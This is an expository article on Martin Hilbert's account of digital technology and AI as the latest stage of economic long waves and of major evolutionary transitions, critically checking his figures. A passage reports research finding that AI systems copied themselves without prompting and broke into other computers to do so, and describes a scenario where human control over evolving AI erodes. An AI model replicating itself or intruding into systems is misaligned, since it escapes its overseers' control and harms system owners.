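# Martin Hilbert on digital technology as a stage of social and human evolution

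## History as ages of material, energy and information

Martin Hilbert (born 1977) is a social scientist at the University of California, Davis, who studies how digital technology changes societies. He worked for about 15 years at the United Nations Economic Commission for Latin America and the Caribbean, where he contributed to the region's plans for digital development. He completed his doctorate at the University of Southern California under Manuel Castells, the sociologist of the "information age". In much of his research, he estimates how much information the world's machines can store, send and process.

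Hilbert has built a historical argument around those measurements, in which digital technology, including artificial intelligence, is the latest stage of a process that began with stone tools. He has argued this from innovation theory, the study of how new technologies arise and spread, and, with two biologists, from evolution. He concludes from both that people and algorithms already form one system. *Digital technology and social change* (Hilbert, 2020), a six-page review in the journal *Dialogues in Clinical Neuroscience*, presents the argument from innovation theory.

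### Creative destruction and long waves

The theory starts with the economist Joseph Schumpeter, who held that capitalist economies grow by replacing old products, firms and methods with new ones, a process he named creative destruction. He pictured this process as overlapping waves of different lengths, since a fashion may last a season and a generation of machinery a decade.

The longest economic cycles are called long waves, or Kondratieff waves. In the 1920s the Soviet economist Nikolai Kondratieff thought he saw two full cycles of expansion, stagnation and recession, each about half a century long, in the records of the industrial countries, and a third that had begun around 1900. Schumpeter argued that major innovations come in clusters, and that a long wave is the spread of one cluster through the whole economy.

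Hilbert argues that only general purpose technologies can drive a wave of that size. He takes his test for them from Carlota Perez, a Venezuelan economist who has worked on technological revolutions since the 1970s. Such a technology must be cheap and getting cheaper, available in practically unlimited supply and useful almost everywhere. It must also lower the cost of capital, labour and products while changing their quality. Perez came to the idea while investigating the oil price shock of the 1970s. In *A Conversation with Carlota Perez*, an interview with Lebdioui (2025), she recalled finding that everything in a modern economy used oil or electricity or contained some petrochemical. When she asked what would happen once oil was expensive, she found that microelectronics was becoming cheap and concluded that it would take over as the driver of innovation.

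Perez also explains why each wave brings a crisis, and Hilbert adopts her explanation. Competition and the pursuit of profit push firms to take up a new technology quickly, while laws, schools, welfare systems and habits of government change more slowly because of routine, ideology and vested interests. Until these institutions catch up, society suffers financial bubbles, lost jobs and political unrest. Her example is mass production. Henry Ford's assembly line began running in 1913, but the institutions that spread its benefits widely, including the welfare state, were fully developed only after 1945, following the Depression, fascism and a world war. Hilbert expects every wave to bring early enthusiasm about economic opportunities and then the discovery of social costs, and he sees the present complaints about digital technology as part of this pattern.

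### Three metaparadigms

Hilbert's contribution is to sort the waves by what they transform. Archaeologists name early ages after the dominant material (stone, bronze, iron), and he groups these ages into a first metaparadigm, the transformation of material. The industrial revolutions make up the second, the transformation of energy, with waves of water power, steam, electricity and motors. The third, the transformation of information, began in the second half of the twentieth century. The table compares his dates for the industrial waves and their successor with the starting decades that Perez gives in *What Is AI's Place in History?* (2024) for her five technological revolutions.

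| Hilbert's wave | Dates | Length in years | Perez's revolution | Start | Years to the next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water-powered machinery | 1770–1850 | 80 | Industrial revolution | 1770s | about 60 |
| Steam | 1850–1900 | 50 | Steam and railways | 1830s | about 40 |
| Electricity | 1900–1940 | 40 | Steel, electricity, heavy engineering | 1870s | about 40 |
| Motors | 1940–1970s | 30 to 40 | Oil, the automobile, mass production | 1910s | about 60 |
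| Information | 1970s onward | at least two waves | Information and communications technology | 1970s | over 50 so far |

Hilbert sees more than one long wave within the information metaparadigm. Claude Shannon's 1948 theory of communication defined the bit and set a limit on how much information a channel can carry reliably. By the early 1990s, engineers had reached that limit for practical purposes. Internet connections and mobile phones then spread at record speed and left behind far more data than people could read, so the problem changed from moving information to using it. Hilbert calls the present phase the age of algorithms, in which machines turn stored data into knowledge that someone can act on, mostly by learning patterns from examples.

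Dividing history into ages of material, energy and information simplifies it. Perez's definition of a technological revolution includes a cheap input, often a source of energy and sometimes a material, and new infrastructure that usually speeds up transport and communication. Her cases mix all of these. Electrical equipment and long-distance cables depended on cheap steel, the age of oil was also the age of plastics, and the telegraph crossed the oceans long before anyone had defined a bit. One can still say that energy mattered most in the nineteenth century and information matters most now, but that is a judgement about emphasis. Hilbert has numbers for the present age but offers no measure that would settle the question for the earlier ones.

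### Measuring the information age

Hilbert and Priscila López published their inventory of the world's information capacity in *Science* in 2011. *How to Measure the World's Technological Capacity to Communicate, Store, and Compute* (Hilbert and López, 2012) explains their method. The inventory covered 60 kinds of technology between 1986 and 2007, from books, vinyl records and X-ray films to hard disks and memory cards, and drew on more than 1,100 sources. For each kind, Hilbert and López multiplied the number of devices in the world by the performance of one device. A photograph and a page of print hold information in different forms, so they converted everything into "optimally compressed" bits, roughly the number of binary digits that remain after the best available software removes redundancy.

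By this count the world could store 2.6 exabytes in 1986 and 309 exabytes in 2007 (an exabyte is a billion billion bytes). In the late 1980s less than 1 per cent of storage capacity was digital. Digital storage overtook analogue in 2002, the year from which Hilbert dates the digital age. By 2007 almost 94 per cent of capacity was digital, according to *Ph.D. student calculates how much information is in the world*, USC Annenberg's announcement of the study.

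The 2020 paper adds that the digital share had reached 99 per cent by 2012, five years after the inventory ends. On his web page *Information & Communication Quantity*, Hilbert describes the figures up to 2014 as extrapolations from the earlier estimates. The extrapolation is modest. If total capacity kept growing by 25 to 35 per cent a year while the analogue stock stayed constant, the analogue share would fall from 6 per cent to between 1.3 and 2 per cent in five years, and the disposal of old video cassettes could account for the remaining fall to 1 per cent.

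Hilbert puts the growth in capacity to store and communicate information at 25 to 35 per cent a year. "Communicate" here has to mean two-way telecommunication, which grew by 28 per cent a year in the inventory. Broadcasting grew by only about 7 per cent a year, close to the growth of the world economy. Television nevertheless carried well over nine-tenths of all the bits that technology transmitted, and telecommunication still accounted for less than 3 per cent in 2007.

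A quantity that grows by a fraction *g* each year doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) years, which is 3.1 years at 25 per cent growth and 2.3 years at 35 per cent. Hilbert's rounded "2.5 to 3 years" falls within this range. The inventory's storage totals are consistent with this, as they rose from 2.6 to 309 exabytes in 21 years, doubling almost seven times, or about once every three years.

Hilbert's abstract says that every 2.5 to 3 years humanity can store more information than since the beginning of civilisation. This follows from the doubling time, because each doubling adds as much capacity as existed before it. Growing from 8 to 16, for example, adds 8. Anything that grows at a steady percentage, such as a savings account, follows the same pattern, but digital storage doubles unusually fast. At 6 per cent a year, the world economy would take twelve years to double.

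Hilbert and López counted installed storage capacity because they had no reliable statistics on how full the world's disks were, so a blank disk counts as much as a full one. For the internet, they could compare capacity with use. If every subscription in 2007 had run at its advertised speed around the clock, the total traffic would have been 13,600 exabytes. The infrastructure carried about 68 exabytes, or half of one per cent of that. Nobody knows what share of storage was in use, though it was surely higher. The inventory also includes copies, so a film on a million hard disks is counted a million times. A doubling of storage capacity is therefore not evidence that people know twice as much, or that what they keep is twice as valuable.

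Computing power grew faster than either storage or telecommunication. The 2020 paper gives a growth rate of about 80 per cent a year, or a doubling about every 14 months. The earlier study by Hilbert and López reports separate rates of 61 per cent for general-purpose computers, such as laptops and servers, and 86 per cent for chips dedicated to one task. The combined capacity of both types rose from 730 trillion instructions per second in 1986 to 196 billion billion in 2007. That is growth of 81 per cent a year, which agrees with the 2020 figure.

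Hilbert writes that computing grew three times as fast as storage and that this let people analyse their data automatically. The growth rate behind that comparison, however, covers many kinds of hardware. General-purpose computers made up 41 per cent of total computing capacity in 1986 and 3 per cent in 2007. Most of the rest was graphics chips drawing pictures on screens, along with the controllers inside cars and microwave ovens. The 61 per cent rate for general-purpose computers, a little over twice the rate for storage, better reflects the machines people were using to analyse data at the time. The higher rate is more relevant in hindsight, because graphics chips later became the standard hardware for machine learning.

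Hilbert also reports that countries outside the high-income group went from having 16 per cent of the world's installed bandwidth in the late 1980s to more than half after 2015, with China in the lead. Since most people live outside the rich countries, equal totals still leave a wide gap per person. Within countries, people with higher incomes still tend to have more bandwidth. Hilbert expects that divide to be permanent because income inequality persists and the question has shifted from whether people have a connection to how much capacity it gives them.

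### Whether long waves exist, and whether they shorten

These measurements show that digital capacity grew very fast, but not that history moves in waves, which economists have disputed for a century. Kondratieff's evidence was thin. According to *Are Long Waves 50 Years?* (Hecht, 2023), he took eight English and five French data series, fitted a trend to each, and smoothed what was left over with nine-year moving averages. Smoothing removes short fluctuations and can leave slow swings even in random data, so a researcher who looks for long waves this way is likely to find some.

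Later researchers have used better methods but still have little data. *A Spectral Analysis of World GDP Dynamics* is among the results more favourable to long cycles. It decomposes the record of world output from 1870 to 2007 into regular cycles and finds one of 52 to 53 years, at a significance level between 4 and 5 per cent. Random data would produce a cycle that strong about once in 20 to 25 attempts, so the result only just meets the usual 5 per cent threshold, and the record covers little more than two and a half such cycles. For France in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, Diebolt, in *Cliometrics of Economic Cycles in France*, finds no dominant cycle, short or long. Metz (2011), in *Do Kondratieff waves exist?*, describes the methods of proof as still highly controversial, and *Wavelet Estimation of Kondratieff Waves* notes how much each method depends on the way researchers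 prepare the data. Even *A Hard-Science Approach to Kondratieff's Economic Cycle* (2024), a defence of the cycle based on physical quantities, acknowledges that earlier writers drew bold conclusions from ambiguous monetary and financial figures.

Korotayev, Bilyuga and Shishkina (2020), in *Which Countries Generate Kondratieff Waves in Global GDP Growth Rate Dynamics*, find that since 1960 the wave has been visible in world growth rates but hardly at all in those of the rich countries, and that developing countries now generate it. This result supports the existence of the wave but makes it harder to explain by technology. If clusters of new technology drove the wave, we would expect it to be clearest where firms adopted the technology first.

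Perez avoids the problem by not relying on the cycles. She told Lebdioui that the long-wave theorists' sequence of upswings and downswings is "unexplained", and she instead studies how each set of technologies spreads and how institutions respond. Hilbert could do the same. His periods can still classify history by dominant technology whether or not output rises and falls on schedule, and he accepts that history could also be classified in other ways, such as by advances in medicine, warfare, institutions or communication. But such a classification gives no grounds for predicting when a wave will end or what will follow it.

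It also leaves little support for Hilbert's claim that the waves have tended to become shorter. He argues that new technologies are combinations of existing ones, so a larger stock of technologies offers more combinations and progress accelerates. The shortening is clear in prehistory, since the Stone Age lasted about two million years and the Bronze Age about two thousand. In the industrial period, it depends on whose dates one uses. Hilbert's waves last 80, 50, 40 and then 30 to 40 years. The gaps between Perez's revolutions are about 60, 40, 40 and 60 years, and the current revolution, which she says has broken the record for length, has passed 50 years without a successor. The waves keep getting shorter only if one divides the years since the 1970s into separate waves, as Hilbert does. The claim that waves are getting shorter is also inconsistent with using a regular cycle of 52 or 53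 years as proof that they exist.

Perez's account of the delay suggests why faster invention does not necessarily shorten waves. She blames governments for responding to the crashes of 2000 and 2008 with cheap money and leaving finance in control, whereas earlier generations rebuilt their institutions at the same stage. If she is right, the length of a wave depends at least as much on the pace of institutional change as on the pace of invention, and Hilbert's combinatorial argument concerns only invention.

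### A new wave, or the computing wave continued

Where AI belongs depends on the same disagreement over dates. Perez places it in the revolution that began with the microprocessor in the 1970s, which leapt forward with the internet and may now be doing so again. Her slogan is that "a revolutionary technology is not the same thing as a technological revolution". A revolution needs a whole constellation of connected innovations, and AI runs on chips and networks that the existing constellation provides. She compares AI to plastics, which spread into every industry from the 1930s and destroyed many livelihoods without starting a new age. In October 2025 she still called AI the "latest addition" to the information revolution.

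Perez also compares AI to electricity, which she treats as a branch of the age of steel and Hilbert treats as a wave of its own. Their divisions of history therefore differ well before AI. Perez accepts that a technology can also be a forerunner of a later revolution, as electricity and the computers of the 1950s were, and she thinks AI, combined with biotechnology and new materials, may prepare the way for a sixth.

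For her, the question matters for policy. Governments tend to stand back in the early decades of a revolution while investors experiment, but later they have to regulate the technology and give it a direction. Whether people want governments to stand back from AI or to regulate and direct it will therefore depend on whether they see it as the beginning of a wave or the middle of one.

Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, suggests that AI may be a distinct general purpose technology, potentially as transformative as steam, electricity or computing, and expects the full economic effect to take time. That would not necessarily make AI the start of a new wave in Hilbert's theory, which requires a general purpose technology for every wave but does not rule out several in one wave.

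The most direct test so far uses patents. In *AI as a new emerging technological paradigm*, Damioli, Van Roy and colleagues (2024) start from an argument close to Hilbert's, that AI may be different in kind because it makes predictions, whereas computers calculate and the internet manages information. They looked for patterns seen in earlier technological revolutions among 23,915 companies and other applicants that filed AI patents between 2000 and 2016, and found several. Patenting spread from the computer industry into services, and newcomers displaced established leaders. By 2016, organisations founded since 2000 held 55 per cent of AI patent families (groups of filings for the same invention), compared with 25 per cent of other patents. Applicants also filed 79 per cent more non-AI patents in the three years after their first AI patent than in the three years before, compared with an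 average three-year increase of about 6 per cent across the sample.

The last comparison is weaker than it looks, because the study has no control group and firms that were already expanding may have been the ones to try AI. About 80 per cent of the additional patents came from the tenth of applicants that had patented most beforehand. The search terms were also broad, including "robot", "big data", "virtual reality" and "internet of things", and Perez would count much of what they cover as ordinary progress within the computing revolution. The data end in 2016, before the language models that have made the question pressing.

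The study's conclusion became more cautious before publication. The 2024 working paper ends by suggesting that AI "may indeed generate a paradigmatic shift". When Damioli, Van Roy and colleagues (2025) published the study as *Is artificial intelligence leading to a new technological paradigm?*, they added that AI might instead bring a major radical transformation within the existing paradigm, which is Perez's position. They also observe that a new paradigm usually becomes clear only in retrospect. Hilbert similarly writes of his own scheme that "only time will provide the required empirical evidence".

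## Digital information as a new evolutionary transition

The information age has lasted only a few decades, but Hilbert and two biologists at Macquarie University in Sydney, Michael Gillings and Darrell Kemp, compare it to changes that took billions of years. In *Information in the Biosphere* (2016), they argue that digital technology belongs to the same series of evolutionary transitions as the origins of DNA and language, and that life on Earth is already in the middle of the latest one.

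### From RNA to binary code

The argument rests on the theory of major evolutionary transitions, which the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry set out in 1995. To explain how life became more complex, they identified eight events after which living things stored and passed on information in a new way. In many of these events, units that had reproduced separately could afterwards reproduce only as parts of something larger. For example, two microbes merged into the complex cell from which all animals and plants descend.

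Gillings and colleagues describe this history as a succession of replicators. A replicator is anything, such as a gene, that exists in varying copies that can become more or less common. Early life stored its information in RNA, a fragile molecule. DNA took over because it is more stable and cells copy it more accurately. Much later, humans developed language and culture, which spread by learning. Each new replicator relied on the ones before it. Culture, for example, relies on brains that genes help to build. The table gives the paper's comparison, but the values are only indicative.

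| | RNA | DNA | Culture | Digital code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Period | before 3.8 billion years ago | since then | last 100,000 years | present onward |
| Errors per copying event | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻¹⁰ | many in speech, few in print | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹⁷ |
| Largest amount of information | 3 × 10⁴ bases | 10¹¹ base pairs | 10⁸ words (an encyclopedia) | over 8 × 10²⁴ bits |
| Expressed as | catalytic RNA, protocells | organisms | human minds | natural and artificial intelligence |

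The intervals between steps get shorter. Complex cells appeared a billion years after DNA, and animals with nervous systems about two billion years after that. Language followed 500 million years later, writing 100,000 years after language, and printing 4,500 years after writing. The move from analogue to digital storage took less than 30 years. Part of this acceleration comes from the choice of steps. Writing and printing count separately here, although neither was on the 1995 list, and a history focused on microbes could include many more steps in the first three billion years.

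### Five properties of a replicator

Gillings and colleagues argue that digital code is the next replicator, and they support this by comparing it with DNA in terms of storage, replication, expression, selection and variation.

The paper puts the world's digital storage at about 5 × 10²¹ bytes in 2014, extrapolating from Hilbert and López's inventory. Each DNA base pair is one of four possibilities and so takes two bits, so a byte can hold four base pairs. One genome for each of the 7.2 billion people then alive would fill about 10¹⁹ bytes, about 1/500 of the digital total. The paper also compares computers with brains, but less convincingly, because it sets all the world's general-purpose computers against one person's brain. Those computers passed 10¹⁸ instructions a second by 2007, and a brain performs an estimated 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ operations a second, so the computers together equalled somewhere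 between ten and a few thousand brains.

Digital code's clearest advantage is in replication. Spoken words drift as people repeat them, and writing and print slowed the drift much as DNA improved on RNA. Shannon's theory shows that a sender who stays within a channel's capacity can make the error rate as small as desired, so people can copy a file indefinitely with almost no loss. The paper's numbers are less reliable than this principle. At the least accurate end of its range, digital copying is less accurate than DNA. To support the most accurate end, the paper cites the "15-17 significant decimal digits" of a commercial laptop, but that figure is the precision of the machine's arithmetic, not a measure of how often it miscopies a file.

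A gene has an effect only when a cell uses it to make something, a process biologists call expression. Digital information likewise has no effect until someone or something acts on it. For a long time, that was usually a person reading a screen. Gillings and colleagues argue that algorithms now express digital information directly, for instance when they set prices or choose what web users see.

Selection occurs because people copy some messages many times and ignore others. The paper describes this process as more Lamarckian than Darwinian, after Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, who thought organisms passed on traits they had acquired during life. Most of Wikipedia's 750 million edits, for example, were deliberate changes that later versions inherited. Digital items also compete only to be copied, without the struggle for food or territory that limits organisms, so a video can reach an enormous audience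 within hours and vanish days later. The paper's closest example of natural selection is the contest between computer viruses and antivirus programs, which is mostly automatic.

Digital copying is so accurate that accidental mutations are rare, although the speed of copying may make up for some of this. Variation in digital code comes mainly from recombination, the joining of existing pieces. The largest known genomes would fill about 30 gigabytes, half the storage of an ordinary smartphone in 2015, and in principle any digital file can combine with any other. The paper's examples include programs that compose in the style of Mozart and data mining that finds new correlations. Hilbert later makes a similar argument that more technologies allow more combinations. Both arguments overlook that most combinations are useless, so the pace of improvement also depends on how quickly someone can find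 the good ones.

### When digital storage would match all DNA

In the paper's best-known claim, Gillings and colleagues forecast that digital storage, growing at 30 to 38 per cent a year, will take about 110 years to rival the information in all the DNA in Earth's cells. That DNA comes to about 5.3 × 10³⁷ base pairs, or 1.325 × 10³⁷ bytes.

The waiting time is ln(1.325 × 10³⁷ / 5 × 10²¹) / ln(1 + *g*), where *g* is the yearly growth rate. It is 110 years at 38 per cent and 135 years at 30 per cent, so the headline uses the fastest rate in the range. The paper also gives a doubling time of 2.5 years, which implies a wait of 128 years. At 25 per cent, the bottom of Hilbert's 2020 range, the wait would be 159 years. The starting quantities matter much less, since a tenfold error in the estimate of the world's DNA would move the date by only seven to nine years.

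In the abstract, however, Gillings and colleagues write that digital information has "reached a similar magnitude to information in the biosphere". By their own figures, it is about fifteen orders of magnitude smaller. Digital storage exceeds DNA only in the narrower comparison, which counts one genome per person and no other species. The total for all DNA counts every cell of every organism, including the nearly identical copies in the trillions of cells in each human body.

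Limits on electricity supply could end the growth sooner. The paper reports that data centres went from 1 per cent of world electricity use to almost 3 per cent in a decade, and that further expansion will need more energy or a major technical advance. Real equipment uses far more energy than the theoretical minimum. By Landauer's principle, only erasing information must use energy, at least *kT* ln 2 per bit, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* the absolute temperature. At room temperature, erasing 1.325 × 10³⁷ bytes once at this minimum would take less than 1 per cent of the electricity the world uses in a year.

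The amount of material needed is a harder constraint. A 20-terabyte hard disk weighs about 700 grams, and enough of them to match the planet's DNA would weigh six times as much as the Moon. DNA holds the same amount of information in under 60 billion tonnes. Disks would have to store about eight billion times more data per gram to match it, so the forecast depends on engineers being able to keep making storage more compact for another century.

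A different measurement gives a similar date. Lingam and colleagues (2023), in *Planetary Scale Information Transmission in the Biosphere and Technosphere*, estimated how much information moves between organisms each second. They considered only single-celled organisms without a nucleus, such as bacteria, living in dense colonies called biofilms. They took 7 × 10²⁹ cells with six neighbours each, assumed that 0.4 per cent are signalling at any moment, and set the rate for each pair at 10⁻⁴ bits a second, or one bit about every three hours. The product is 1.7 × 10²⁴ bits a second. All human conversation comes to about 3 × 10¹¹ bits a second, and internet traffic in 2017 came to 3.8 × 10¹⁴. If traffic keeps growing at 26 per cent a year, it will exceed the biofilm rate around 2113.

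The close agreement with the 2016 forecast is mostly luck, though Lingam and colleagues find it intriguing. Their forecast closes a gap of nine orders of magnitude with growth of 26 per cent a year, whereas that of Gillings and colleagues closes a gap of fifteen with growth of 38 per cent. At 26 per cent, the storage gap would take about 154 years to close. The signalling rate is also uncertain. Some experiments with the bacterium *E. coli* found rates a hundred times higher, which would delay the crossover by 20 years. Both forecasts assume a century of uninterrupted exponential growth, an assumption that Lingam and colleagues call "equivocal".

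Even if we knew exactly when the digital total passed the DNA total, we would learn little about evolution. Hilbert and López's totals include copies and empty disks, and a byte of random noise counts as much as a byte of a working gene. Lingam and colleagues suggest that later work could measure semantic information, which is what a system needs to know to survive, or functional information, which depends on how rare it is for a sequence to do a given job. Nobody yet has a figure of either kind for all DNA or all digital code.

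### Competition or a superorganism

Gillings and colleagues expect biological and digital information to become steadily more dependent on each other until they reach a critical point. The two might then compete through natural selection or fuse into a superorganism, a larger unit like an ant colony, in which people and machines divide the work of handling information with little conflict. Fusion might be attractive, they argue, because the human brain may be close to the limits set by its energy supply and wiring, and digital memory and processing offer a way past those limits without waiting for genes to change.

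The older partner has not always fared well in this kind of cooperation. In a popular version of the paper for The Conversation, the three describe past transitions as the "enslavement of the old information carriers". RNA became a messenger for DNA, free-living bacteria became power generators inside larger cells, and most cells in an animal's body now exist to support the few that reproduce. In Macquarie University's announcement of the paper, Gillings added that any symbiosis can turn parasitic. People in a superorganism with little internal conflict could therefore have lost most of their independence.

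The choice may also be too narrow. Sherwin (2024), in *Pan-Evo*, suggests that biological and digital information could diverge, as new species do when they settle in different habitats. Humans and AI thrive in very different environments, so they might have little to compete for.

### Dependence on people

Digital code seems a poor competitor because people supply its electricity, build its hardware and decide what to copy. Gillings and colleagues reply that a digital system without energy or instructions to reproduce is much like a starving animal or a plant that can no longer reproduce. They add that engineers can already give an artificial system the drive to survive and reproduce.

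The reply is sound about energy, since every organism has to get it from somewhere. It works less well for copying, because a file, unlike a healthy animal, has never had its own means of reproduction. A virus would have been a better example, because it evolves very effectively even though it cannot reproduce without a host's cells. Something can therefore depend on people and still be a replicator. It matters more who decides which copies survive, and in most of the paper's examples people do.

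Szathmáry has since taken up this question with Müller and Steels. Their paper *Evolvable AI* (2026) distinguishes a "breeder" scenario, in which humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from an "ecosystem" scenario, in which AI systems spread in an open environment and human control erodes. In experiments with simple digital organisms, ecosystem conditions reliably produced cheating and parasitism. The three researchers think AI could bring about a new major transition if it reaches that stage.

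The philosopher Maarten Boudry thinks that stage is a long way off. In *What Does AI Want?*, he argues that genes have interests only because what they do affects how many copies of them there will be. Nothing comparable happens to a language model in use, whose makers choose its successors much as breeders choose dogs. In their *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller and colleagues point out that AI systems have already copied themselves without explicit prompting, and have broken into other computers to do it. These results remove part of the 2016 objection, since copying no longer always needs a person. But Müller and colleagues acknowledge that the behaviour did not evolve, and the machines still run on hardware and power that people provide. *The evolution of AI* (2026), an Open Forum essay, accepts that AI systems are growing in scale and working in teams, as units did in past transitions,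 but notes that ordinary evolution also produces such changes.

### What would make people and AI one individual

Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, distinguishes transitions that only change how life stores information from those that also create a new unit of selection, which a superorganism would have to be. A beehive is such a unit because hives differ and produce daughter hives that resemble them. Human societies also differ and sometimes replace one another, but they do not produce offspring in this way. According to *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*, biologists have criticised the 1995 list on the same ground, because the origin of language did not merge free-living people into a higher-level individual. Storing and copying information is enough for digital code to join the paper's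 series, as it was for culture, but it gives no reason to expect a superorganism.

Rainey illustrates selection on a combined unit with an experiment. Sixty small wells each held a mixture of red and green bacteria, and the green ones grew slightly faster. Every 48 hours the experimenters picked 30 wells and used each to start two new ones. When they picked at random, green had taken over every well after 35 rounds, but when they picked the wells with the most even mixture, both types survived. Selection among wells had overcome green's advantage within each well, even though the bacteria could not organise this themselves.

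Rainey thinks a simple rule could take the experimenters' role for people and AI. If every child received a device carrying what the parents' AI had learned, the human and the AI would pass to the next generation together. Families with a more successful pairing would leave more descendants, and selection would begin to act on the human-AI pair.

In *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, Rainey and Hochberg (2025) consider a looser arrangement, in which a single AI system spreads through society without reproducing. They compare it to a complex cell, in which AI would coordinate information as the nucleus does, while humans supplied energy and reproduction. They argue that the two could come to function "as an integrated evolutionary individual subject to selection at the collective level". According to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation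 and Convergence* (2025), they see early signs of this in AI's influence on whom people marry and what work they find, and in the growing difficulty of managing without it. They present this integration as speculation about the future, whereas Gillings and colleagues had written nine years earlier that "we are already in the midst of a major evolutionary transition", largely because people had become dependent on digital technology.

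Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, responds that dependence does not make two things one mind. A driver may be lost without a navigation system, but the system is still an external aid. Shi ranks human–AI relations in five levels, from using a tool to sharing a single set of memories that both partners can draw on and revise, and classes the highest level as "not established". Shi's test is separate from Rainey's, since a beehive is an evolutionary individual but does not have one mind.

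Rainey also became more exact about the biology in *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (2026), which places today's language models among systems that persist and improve without having offspring. Such systems can change which people prosper, but they do not produce new human–AI pairs that inherit their parents' traits, so the combination falls short of a full evolutionary individual. Rainey considers AI handed down from parents to children the clearest candidate for a transition, but suggests that companies could also provide the right conditions. A firm that stored its routines and decisions in an AI system could copy the system to a new site and recruit staff around it, producing something like a daughter firm. Competition would favour the firms that copied themselves most faithfully, and those firms would tend to keep the employees who did as the system required.

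## Whether people and algorithms already form one system

Hilbert thinks the integration that Rainey and Hochberg describe as a possibility has already happened. In *Not so science fiction after all, the internet could out-evolve humanity*, Gillings, Kemp and Hilbert (2016) wrote that people had "passed the point of no return" in merging with digital technology. Hilbert repeated this claim in his 2020 paper. In *AI and Our Next Evolution*, Russell (2024) quotes him as saying that AI "is part of the human system".

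### The argument and its figures

The 2020 paper gives the fullest version of the argument:

1. Suppose another species left almost all its decisions about distributing energy, three-quarters of those about distributing resources and a third of those about reproduction to an intelligent system. Anyone studying the species would treat it and the system as one.
2. Humans have left these decisions to AI.
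3. Humans and AI have therefore merged, and there is no way back.

The conclusion goes further than the premises, because a species that hands over decisions might later take them back. The comparison with another species is also weaker than it seems. Hilbert writes that we would not see "two distinct and independent systems", but two things can depend on each other and still be distinct. Leafcutter ants cannot live without the fungus they farm, and biologists study the two together but still count them as separate species. Gillings and colleagues warn that such a symbiosis could turn parasitic, which also makes sense only if there are still two partners.

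The figures also have problems. For energy, Hilbert cites a 2012 article by Ramchurn and three co-authors, but it does not support his statement that the grid "is in the hands of AI". Its title calls the smart grid "a grand challenge for artificial intelligence", and it describes a grid they hoped engineers would build. Software would shift demand to times of plentiful wind and sun, schedule the charging of electric cars and repair faults. In most countries, they wrote, the existing grid had changed very little since its installation, and utilities read most household meters only every few months. Russell also writes that AIs manage energy distribution across the country, but gives no share. Even a fully automated grid would distribute only electricity, and many cars and boilers still burn fuel.

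Hilbert writes that AI executes three out of four transactions on the US stock markets, and treats this as three-quarters of all resource distribution. The figure covers only share trading, which mostly moves existing shares from one owner to another. Wages, taxes, household budgets and public spending also determine who gets what. In *Our Cyborg Future*, a UC Davis article about the 2016 work, Hilbert went further and said that AI manages 80 per cent of our economic transactions.

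Hilbert's figure of three-quarters is close to other estimates for share trading. The Stockholm Resilience Centre (2017) put the algorithmic share of trading volume at up to 70 per cent in the United States and 30 to 50 per cent in European equities, and Russell gives about 70 per cent for stock trading in 2024. However, Hilbert's source is his own study of currency trading, *How Complexity and Uncertainty Grew with Algorithmic Trading* (Hilbert and Darmon, 2020). In it, Hilbert and Darmon collected other people's estimates for several markets and noted that the definitions were inconsistent. On one platform in 2011, people trading euros and dollars by hand made up about 75 per cent of customers but placed 3.7 per cent of orders. The share of trading done by machines could therefore be about a quarter or more than nine-tenths, depending on whether one counts customers or orders. Large orders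 usually still involved a person.

Many trading programs also decide less than the word "outsourced" suggests. With an execution algorithm, a person chooses what to buy and sets limits on time and volume. The program then splits the order into small pieces to avoid pushing up the price, as floor brokers used to do.

The figure for reproduction comes from a 2013 study by Cacioppo and colleagues, which compared marriages by where the couples had met and found that about one in three American marriages began online. That third includes couples who met in chat rooms, where no algorithm matched them. Dating sites influence the choice of partner by selecting which profiles people see, but the couple still decide whether to marry and have children. In 2016 Gillings and colleagues wrote only that algorithms were "taking a role" in human pair-bonding, but by 2020 Hilbert was counting a third of procreation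 decisions as outsourced.

Hilbert also argues that people trust AI with their lives through anti-lock brakes and autopilots. An anti-lock system monitors the speed of the wheels and eases the brakes when one is about to lock. Whether this is AI depends on the definition. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) includes systems that follow predefined rules, which would include anti-lock brakes. Hilbert notes that many practitioners now use "AI" to mean machine learning, which would exclude ordinary anti-lock brakes. The broad definition supports his example, but it would also mean that people and algorithms began to merge long before 2002, when his digital age begins, because both devices were already in use.

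### Algorithms in currency markets and on Wikipedia

Even accurate shares would show only how much work algorithms do. In their currency study, Hilbert and Darmon took up the more useful question of how a whole market's behaviour changes as algorithms join it. They examined the bid-ask spread, the gap between the highest price a buyer offers and the lowest a seller will accept, for eight currency pairs on a Swiss marketplace from 2007 to 2017. They divided each pair's trades into two-month periods and kept the first 1.75 million from each period, for a total of 528 sequences and 924 million trades. They sorted the spreads into 20 size classes and then into 200 finer ones, which is roughly like reading prices to one more decimal place.

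For each sequence, they calculated three quantities in bits. All three are based on Shannon's entropy, *H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, which is zero when one outcome is certain and highest when all outcomes are equally likely.

- Predictable information, *E*, is the amount that past spreads reveal about future ones, or *H*(future) − *H*(future | past).
- Predictive complexity, *C*, is the amount a model has to remember about the past to make the best possible predictions.
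- Remaining uncertainty, *h*, is the entropy of the next spread when one already knows the earlier ones.

Complexity and uncertainty can vary separately. The sequences ABABAB… and ABBABABBAB… both repeat exactly, so neither leaves any uncertainty, but the second takes more memory to predict.

Hilbert and Darmon could not see which orders came from algorithms, so they combined published estimates of the algorithmic share of currency trading into a single curve. It rises from less than 15 per cent before 2007 to about 70 per cent in 2018. They then tested how well this curve predicted each quantity, allowing for that quantity's value in the previous period and for differences in growth, inflation, interest rates and unemployment between the two economies.

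As algorithmic trading grew, the spreads became simpler and more predictable when sorted into the 20 coarse classes, but more complex and less predictable when sorted into the 200 fine ones. The effects were small, since a one-standard-deviation increase in algorithmic trading was associated with a change of about a tenth of a standard deviation in the measures.

Trading between the euro and the Australian dollar illustrates the change. In early 2007 the data contain only 24 different spreads, most of them round numbers. At the end of 2017 there were 145. The total uncertainty about a spread is the uncertainty about its coarse class plus the uncertainty about the fine class within it:

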